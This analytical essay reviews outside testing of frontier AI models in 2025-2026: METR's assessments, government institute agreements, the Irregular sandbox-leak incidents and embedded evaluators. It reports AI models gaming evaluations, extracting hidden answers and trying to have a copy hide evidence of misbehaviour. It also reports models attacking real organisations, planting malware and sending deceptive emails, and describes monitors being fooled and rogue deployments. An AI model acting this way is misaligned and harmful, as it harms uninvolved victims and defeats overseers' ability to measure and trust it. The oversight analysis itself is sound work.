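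METR had more than a week, but the survey asked only about the longest access, so other testers may have had much less. The most worrying detail in the press reports is that testers said they found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. Automation can speed up existing tests, but it probably helps less with abilities that nobody thought to test for. If o3 had such an ability and it took as long to find, METR would have missed it in 15 days.

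Other developers' answers to the same survey show that outside testing was far from standard in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI reported no outside testing before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported more than three weeks of access without limits on queries, but it would not name the evaluators and wrote that it *intended* to share its model with them. OpenAI did name its testers and published summaries of their findings.

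### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the railfree version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its coding tool. METR (2026) then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR could not settle on a figure because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

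To see why cheating matters so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four.

- If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 3 of 10 tasks, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts with cheating, it succeeds on 3 of 6, and the time horizon is 20 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 7 of 10, and the time horizon is longer than 20 hours.

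METR's real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, but the three methods gave very different results for the same reason.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its usual method may underestimate the model, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. But counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for finding the answer to a test, which would rarely be possible in real work.

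METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the highest risk level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion seems plausible, but it is less independent than a measurement by METR would have been.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report's text. Both sides understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. METR considers such reviews reasonable because they allow developers to share technical details. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the assessment as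 robust formal oversight.

### What more time could and could not fix

More time could have narrowed the range of METR's three estimates, although METR does not blame a short deadline for them. METR could have closed the loopholes that Sol exploited and run the tasks again, or tried different instructions, since it believes the wording affects how often models cheat. Each change takes time because someone has to read what the model did, decide whether it was cheating, repair the task and check that the repair has not created a new loophole.

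Computing power can replace some of this time. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. OpenAI also continued to test Sol's safeguards during a preview before the general release. But a program can run such a search around the clock only if it can detect a successful attack. Deciding whether a clever shortcut counts as cheating is much harder to automate.

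Other problems would remain even with unlimited time. METR's tasks are too short to measure a model that can do several weeks' work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the longest take a person about a day. Longer tasks would help with later models, but METR would have to write them and measure how long people take to do them. Faulty test environments are also a danger. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models at two outside testers had acted beyond the intended limits of their tests.

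A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. Callahan argues in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that this undermines any approval based on behaviour in tests.

METR draws a more hopeful conclusion. OpenAI noticed and reported Sol's misconduct, so it would probably also have noticed something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. OpenAI also avoids training the model on its chain of thought in ways that could teach it to hide its intentions. This argument is convincing only as long as models misbehave openly. METR says it might become more worried if a future model seemed much better behaved, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. To find out,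 an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, because testing the finished model before release would not be enough, however long the evaluator had.

OpenAI has also changed Sol since METR's test. In August, it released new versions of Sol and a smaller related model, Luna, but kept the July versions in two of its products, Codex and Work. OpenAI assessed the new versions itself and applied the same safeguards. A notes company that read METR's June report would still have to find out which version its summariser used.

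### Voluntary agreements with two governments

OpenAI also has voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI. Both had early access to o3, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking. AISI tested its abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, its ability to act on its own, and an early version of the safeguards.

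Their later work went beyond testing a single model before launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers. When it combined them with a method for hijacking the AI agent, it could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the account suggests that CAISI found them only after the launch.

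AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it internal policies, unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without certain guardrails, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. When AISI reported a weakness, OpenAI fixed it and AISI attacked again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and by the end it needed sophisticated methods to get past the whole system.

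This collaboration lasted about three months, compared with METR's 15 days on o3, and AISI could check whether the repairs worked. Its access made some attacks easier than they would be in practice. For example, OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI set off so many alerts while developing its later attacks that an ordinary user would probably have lost access.

Unlike some private evaluators, the two institutes do not depend on developers for their income. But the agreements are voluntary, and OpenAI's account does not give their publication terms or any minimum period of access. In practice, they have continued through a change of government in Washington. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, includes CAISI's tests of biological and hacking skills and AISI's tests of hacking skills. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists AISI's tests of whether the model behaves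 as intended and whether people can monitor it.

### METR's pilot at four developers

Tests before release also miss a danger that begins earlier, when developers use their newest models in their own work. In early 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which the agents keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

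All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's own tests and what it learned from the companies.

| Question | METR's own tests | Information from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Could agents do harm? | Six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended tasks, such as hacking METR's own systems | How they use agents internally |
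| Would agents try? | Cheating in METR's tasks and evaluations | Private reports of incidents, details of training, results of their own experiments |
| Could agents succeed despite the safeguards? | How well models perform without written reasoning, and how misleading that reasoning can be | Details of the models' design and of the monitoring systems, and statements about how they trained the models' reasoning |

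METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expects more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR considers the models' reasoning a useful warning sign partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. If a company was wrong about its training, the reasoning might look clearer and more innocent than it should. METR's experiments reduce this risk but cannot rule it out.

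Anthropic let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks, and later gave the same kind of access to Accenture as a paid evaluator. The researcher played a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the notes used to plan the attacks. Current models have to do their difficult thinking in writing, so METR believes they would find such an attack very hard. An outside evaluator who could only send questions to a model could not have run this test.

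The *Progress Report* describes the other access for all four companies together, so it does not show whether Meta, for example, shared less than Google. METR gave each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. According to METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy, the public report runs to more than 300 pages, so the companies evidently allowed much detail, but readers still cannot judge how important the missing evidence is. OpenAI kept sharing information after the pilot and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire for the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

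METR wants to repeat such assessments at regular intervals instead of tying them to each model launch. Regular assessments would suit risks inside a company, which do not begin on launch day, and would give evaluators more time to fix their tests between rounds. Checks before launch would still be needed, because a new model could reach millions of users between two assessments. Companies would also have to agree to each round, and one that expected a bad result could decline.

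## Irregular: one test supplier for four developers

Pattern Labs, which tested o3's hacking skills in 2025, is now called Irregular. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests in Irregular's simulated networks. Irregular had left open an internet connection that should have been closed. The developers also had chances to notice this, and some of their models kept attacking despite clear signs that the targets were real.

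### What Irregular sells

Irregular builds simulated computer networks that developers use to test how well a model can hack. In a typical capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text (the "flag"). One exercise tests whether a model could help a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company get into a database they aren't allowed to access.

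An assessment usually takes thousands of simulations, because Irregular varies the settings and compares the new model with at least one other. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to do all this.

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, which now has about 50 employees, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*. All four developers are customers, and the company also works for governments. In September 2025, it announced that it had raised $80 million and reached annual revenue in the millions (Irregular, 2025). It publishes some of its results and lists assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in July.

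### How the tests reached real systems

Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Lahav said in November that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests. He also cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

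Irregular made another mistake when it gave a fictional company a name that matched a real website. It normally checks for such matches but missed this one. In four runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. The model obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

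Other incidents did not involve the name. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model that could not reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

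None of these models had to escape from a sealed environment, unlike the OpenAI models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

### When each developer found out

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts. The entries for Meta and Google rely on press reports, including EconoTimes and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

| Developer | When it happened | Who told whom | When the public learned | What was affected |
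|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One incident in January 2026, three in April or later | Anthropic identified three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. It found the January one in August | 30 July; September for the January incident | Three organisations' systems, and further third parties in January |
| OpenAI | OpenAI gives no date | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August | One real website and its data |
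| Meta | Early July | Irregular told Meta | First week of August | A website, whose database the model changed |
| Google | May | Irregular told the developers concerned in late July | 18 September | Systems at three companies |

Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but this does not fit the dates for Anthropic and Meta.

Accounts also differ on who discovered the fault. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the fault until Anthropic reviewed its old tests in response to the Hugging Face attack. Irregular writes that it identified the problem in its own review, but also that it contained the problem after working on it with a customer. Constantin's article says that Irregular informed all four developers, but Anthropic says that it informed Irregular. The dates support Anthropic, since Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. Irregular may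 only have confirmed in its own logs what Anthropic had told it.

The victims did not raise the alarm. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of its three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### One run in 23,500

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Irregular puts the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The figures are compatible but cover different sets of tests.

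Anthropic's figure is the share of reviewed runs in which it found a break-in. Anthropic has not said how many of those runs had an open connection, so the figure is not enough to determine how dangerous an open connection is. If, hypothetically, only 1,200 runs had one, the rate among them would be one in 200.

The AI agents Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts also missed a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed the tests in August while preparing material for METR. One contained the January incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs.

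Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, far lower than the earlier rate of one in 23,500. The rate fell because Anthropic added a vast number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because the models were safer.

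Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident to test how models behave once they are in this situation, which the rate also does not show. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

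Even a low rate of break-ins matters at the scale of commercial testing. A supplier that ran 5,000 simulations on each of 20 models could expect about four break-ins at a rate of one in 23,500. The harm from each can also vary widely, since a single run of Mythos 5 put malicious software on 15 systems.

### Who should have secured and watched the tests

The contracts between Irregular and the developers are not public, so outsiders must rely on later statements. Irregular built the environment and was the obvious party to check that it was sealed. Globes reports that Irregular accepted some responsibility, citing a wrong internet setting on its side. It also blamed its customers' software setup, which it said had disrupted communication between the companies. OpenAI attributes its incident to a misconfigured testing environment and a fictional name that matched a real one.

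Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is generous to its supplier, but it does not settle who would be liable to the victims, organisations that never agreed to take part in a test. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular and its customers did not answer questions about possible legal action.

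Anthropic did control the instructions to its models. It told them they had no internet access but not which systems they were allowed to attack. Either company could probably have found the open connection by trying to load a public website from inside the test environment. Anthropic lists a careful check of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

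Both companies could also have watched the runs more closely. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had started a company-wide security effort in April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to attempt. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that Irregular should have solved this problem before selling tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Software may struggle to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one by its content, but in a network that is supposed to be sealed, any successful connection to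 an outside address is a warning sign, whatever the model sends. A monitor would need to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones only if the test allowed some internet access.

The two companies' checks overlapped, so each could rely on the other to do them. This is the same free-riding problem as between the notes company and its developer, except that here it may have happened without anyone deciding to save money.

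The schedule may also be partly responsible. Developers decide when to launch a model and when to hand it over for testing. If Irregular has two or three days for thousands of simulations, a half-day check takes up a sixth to a quarter of that time.

*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade journal SC Media, criticises AI testing contracts for covering the individual engagement but not the tester's infrastructure. A contract can list the permitted targets correctly and still be useless if the network isn't what both sides think it is. The commentary suggests that buyers should be able to learn, months after a test, whether their runs went through a setup that later proved faulty. Testers would have to record the configuration used in each run, which seems a modest amount of work compared with searching millions of transcripts.

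### One issue or several incidents?

Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, which arose from a single test scenario, and are not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one.

Irregular's claim about a single scenario is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The open connection may well explain all of them, and sealing the network would have prevented every incident. The matching name does not explain them all, and better checks on names would not have prevented the incident involving the program on PyPI.

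Irregular gives no total for the incidents or the victims. Outsiders can't calculate one from the developers' statements, because models from several developers attacked the same real website, so adding up the figures could count it more than once. Woodward also objected that the August report gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the promised improvements and offered no way to verify them.

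The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the victims. Irregular says in the current version of its report that it ensured they were told, so this criticism no longer applies and may never have applied.

The timing of the disclosures is more troubling. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. If it had informed Google in late July, it already knew that Google was. In its August report, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its three breaches until September.

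A security firm has good reasons to keep its customers' names confidential, and a victim may need time to fix a weakness before the public learns of it. But Irregular could have published the number of affected developers without naming them. Instead, the public had to wait for each paying customer to come forward.

### How much the models' conduct matters

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. Claude had been instructed to break into a network and told that it was offline, so it could reasonably have taken real systems for part of the exercise. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that some specialists quoted in the press likewise thought people had exaggerated the danger. Irregular says that the website with the matching name was poorly protected and that most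 leading models could have broken into it.

Anthropic changed its view after a longer investigation. In September, it admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now finds two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

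The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw.

- **Mythos 5** continued to attack even when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.
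- **Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- **The internal research model** had stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. When it reran the model from earlier points in the incident, however, the model usually carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck.

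These results weaken the argument that a false statement about the internet fully explains the incidents. The open connection remains just as important, because Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred in a sealed network. Anthropic also stresses that the models stuck to their assigned tasks, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done.

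Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably detected this behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. METR considers written reasoning a useful warning sign, but this result shows that reasoning can mislead readers even when the model doesn't hide it.

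### The British tests in July

Britain's AISI had a similar problem in the same month, though it did not use Irregular. On 25 July it began a capture-the-flag test in simulated networks and deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised actions on the real internet.

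AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Martin reports that Mythos 5 invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, signed up for outside services and put attack code on a server open to the internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system connected to the server for its intended purpose. AISI told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected.

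Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two organisations counted. All of AISI's runs had an internet connection, and AISI counted any unauthorised action, while Anthropic counted only break-ins.

The British case is useful mainly because it rules out two possible excuses: nobody had told the models that the internet was unavailable, and the instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. AISI still left a gap by not explaining how the models could use the internet. Listing targets was evidently not enough to keep the models within bounds.

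AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Irregular and its customers. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI did not inform OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the detection, and it informed the public the next day. It also published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection. As a government body, it did not have to wait for a paying customer to make a public statement first.

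### The risks of sharing a supplier

Few companies can run such tests, so competing developers end up with the same supplier. Irregular is what Cen calls a choke point, although here the developers are the ones who depend on it. One wrong setting exposed all four developers and, through them, organisations that had never heard of Irregular.

Sharing a supplier also weakens the evidence from the tests. If one firm runs a hacking assessment on four models in the same environment, one fault could distort every result, so a company comparing the models has less reason to be reassured that all four passed. For instance, an open internet connection might have helped models look up information during a test that was meant to be offline, inflating their scores even in runs that did no harm.

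Sharing a supplier also has an advantage. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could look for it in other customers' tests and warn them within days. With four separate suppliers, the other three developers might have kept testing without knowing anything was wrong.

However, a shared supplier cannot freely pass warnings between rivals. Irregular held logs that included the models' written reasoning, which developers often keep secret. Lawyers for all sides had to settle whether it could share the logs with the developers, according to Globes' *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*. Irregular now wants companies to agree, before an incident occurs, on rules for sharing such evidence.

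The incidents do not seem to have hurt Irregular's business. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with it. In September, it was negotiating an investment that would value it at $1.5 billion, more than three times its estimated value a year earlier. Customers may be satisfied with how it responded, or they may have no other supplier to turn to. Either way, it would be unwise to count on suppliers to keep test environments safe for fear of losing customers.

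Developers could divide the work among several suppliers, but they would then have more environments to check. Other evaluators have had failures too. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 AI agents in a test involving Trajectory Labs probed the organisation's website and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access any private data.

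### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic made the most specific changes. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says it follows the same practices and has since resumed the outside tests.

| What Anthropic now asks for | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| No internet by default, and a check of the isolation before every evaluation | The connection was open and nobody had noticed |
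| Proof that the exercise can be solved | Models that could not reach the simulated target looked for others |
| A list of what is in and out of scope | The instructions set no limits on where to look |
| Limits worded as orders ("You should not access the internet") | The models had only a claim about the internet, and it was false |
| Live monitoring that alerts a person and ends the run | Anthropic found the incidents weeks or months later |

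Testers should also have the model try to break out of the environment first, under close supervision and without an internet connection. These practices address the known failures well, but they take time. Anthropic has not set a minimum period for a test, so a supplier with a 48-hour deadline would still be tempted to cut the checks short.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

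On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review was also to set expectations for isolation, monitoring, password handling, when to stop a test and how quickly to report an incident. OpenAI planned to discuss common practices with government institutes, evaluators and other developers. Meta's security team went through more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, EconoTimes reports.

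Irregular disabled the affected test and examined its logs. It promised to document each setup with the customer, recheck fictional names before every run and have people review more of what the models do. It also set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Irregular is preparing a paper on safe testing, including standards for internet access, but by 3 November it had not announced a publication date.

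## Accenture as a paid evaluator inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as its employees. He made the pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. His reasons included the attack on Hugging Face and the less severe incidents at Anthropic. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first such evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so Accenture has two financial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

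### What an evaluator can check from inside

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. An embedded evaluator should have more of all three. It can also examine the company, which testing the model from outside would not allow.

An embedded evaluator can watch training as it happens and see which behaviour the company rewards. In its pilot, METR had to rely partly on four developers' statements about how they had trained their models' written reasoning. An embedded evaluator could compare such statements with the training records.

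An embedded evaluator can also see how decisions are made. If a safety team recommends delaying a launch by two weeks and the executives overrule it, an outside tester sees only that the model came out on schedule. An embedded evaluator could read the recommendation and ask both sides about it.

Checking whether a company keeps its commitments requires the same kind of access. Anthropic now promises to check that its test environments are sealed before every hacking evaluation of an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. An evaluator inside the company could pick ten recent evaluations and look for a record of the check in each. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can verify a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

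Amodei needs this kind of verification for the rest of his plan, in which developers, and later governments, would agree to limit the pace of AI progress. A developer is unlikely to slow down if it has only its rivals' word that they are doing the same. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman soon promised similar access at OpenAI.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that bank supervisors act for a public authority, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and can decide how long they stay.

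### The agreement of 18 September

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating and attacking models, testing their safeguards, and assessing their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Anthropic also expects Accenture's experience with business customers to help. This seems reasonable, because a firm that has installed AI in hospitals may think of tests that a hacking specialist would not, such as checking whether a model leaves out a patient's allergies.

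Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Neither figure is Accenture's fee, since both refer to a whole field of work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can hire other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

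Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without such standards, it was unclear whether Faculty could publish an employee's finding that Anthropic had skipped a promised test, whether Anthropic could call the finding confidential, and who would settle the dispute.

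### The terms announced in October

Anthropic answered some of these questions on 15 October, but mainly for METR. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

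Customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from the rest of its staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

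Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Its findings without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. It can say publicly that a redaction is excessive, but it can't reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers would learn that the two disagree, which they would not if Anthropic had a veto. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic wanted significant control over publication to protect its trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations.

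SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A month after the announcement, METR had the access Anthropic had described when it introduced Accenture, but Accenture apparently did not. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that the law provide for them.

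If Faculty starts in the first tier, Anthropic will pay it, do business with its parent company and approve what it publishes. On 14 October, METR proposed better terms for all evaluators: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These terms would be even more useful for Faculty, because readers have more reason to doubt its independence.

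### Why Accenture has a conflict of interest

The case against Accenture's independence rests on four premises.

1. Accenture earns money when companies adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture on 9 December 2025 and planned to have about 30,000 Accenture staff trained on Claude. The two companies also develop products together for banks, hospitals and public authorities. Amodei called the use of Claude Code by tens of thousands of Accenture's developers Anthropic's largest deployment ever.
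2. A damaging report could reduce that income. A hospital that reads about a serious fault in Claude may postpone its project, and Anthropic could favour another consulting firm for the next joint product.
3. The possible loss could influence the evaluation. Faculty belongs to Accenture, and nobody would need to order a mild report. A manager could simply spend the team's time on less embarrassing questions.
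4. Readers would struggle to detect this influence, because most of the evidence is confidential.

The first premise is well documented. Accenture advertises its "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and sells Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic. The second is plausible, but the loss might be modest. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It could therefore still earn money from a client that switched to OpenAI's models.

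It is much less certain that the money would influence Faculty's staff. Accenture could separate them from the sales teams, pay them without regard to Claude sales and let someone outside the business group approve their reports. Without published rules of this kind, outsiders have to trust that the separation exists.

Accenture also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. If Claude fails at a hospital where Accenture installed it, Accenture has an angry client. Accenture gains when Anthropic finds and repairs a fault, but it may lose business when the public hears about the fault. It is therefore better suited to helping Anthropic improve its models than to assuring the public that they are safe.

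A hypothetical example shows how much a reluctance to publish could matter. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a serious fault, and evaluators never report a fault that isn't there.

| Evaluator | Chance of finding an existing fault | Chance of reporting it once found | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, outside the company | 40% | 100% | 13% |
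| Independent, inside the company | 80% | 100% | 5% |
| Conflicted, inside the company | 80% | 50% | 13% |

The conflicted evaluator finds twice as many faults as the outsider, but its clean report is no more reassuring than the outsider's. Its work would still be worthwhile, because Anthropic could repair the faults that the evaluator reported privately. An unfavourable report from a conflicted evaluator would be especially credible, because publishing it would go against the evaluator's own interest.

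### The researchers' letter and Anthropic's reply

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and set three minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment that depends on its findings.

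Anthropic does not own Accenture, and there is no sign that the fee depends on the results. But the joint business group clearly conflicts with the condition on other commercial business, because a partnership involving 30,000 employees is hard to call insignificant. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also suggests a conflict.

The three conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator. An evaluator with no other business with Anthropic could accept a fixed fee and still meet them. But Anthropic defends only the payment. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that neither source exists yet. These reasons explain why Anthropic is paying an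 evaluator now, but not why it chose a company that also sells Anthropic's products.

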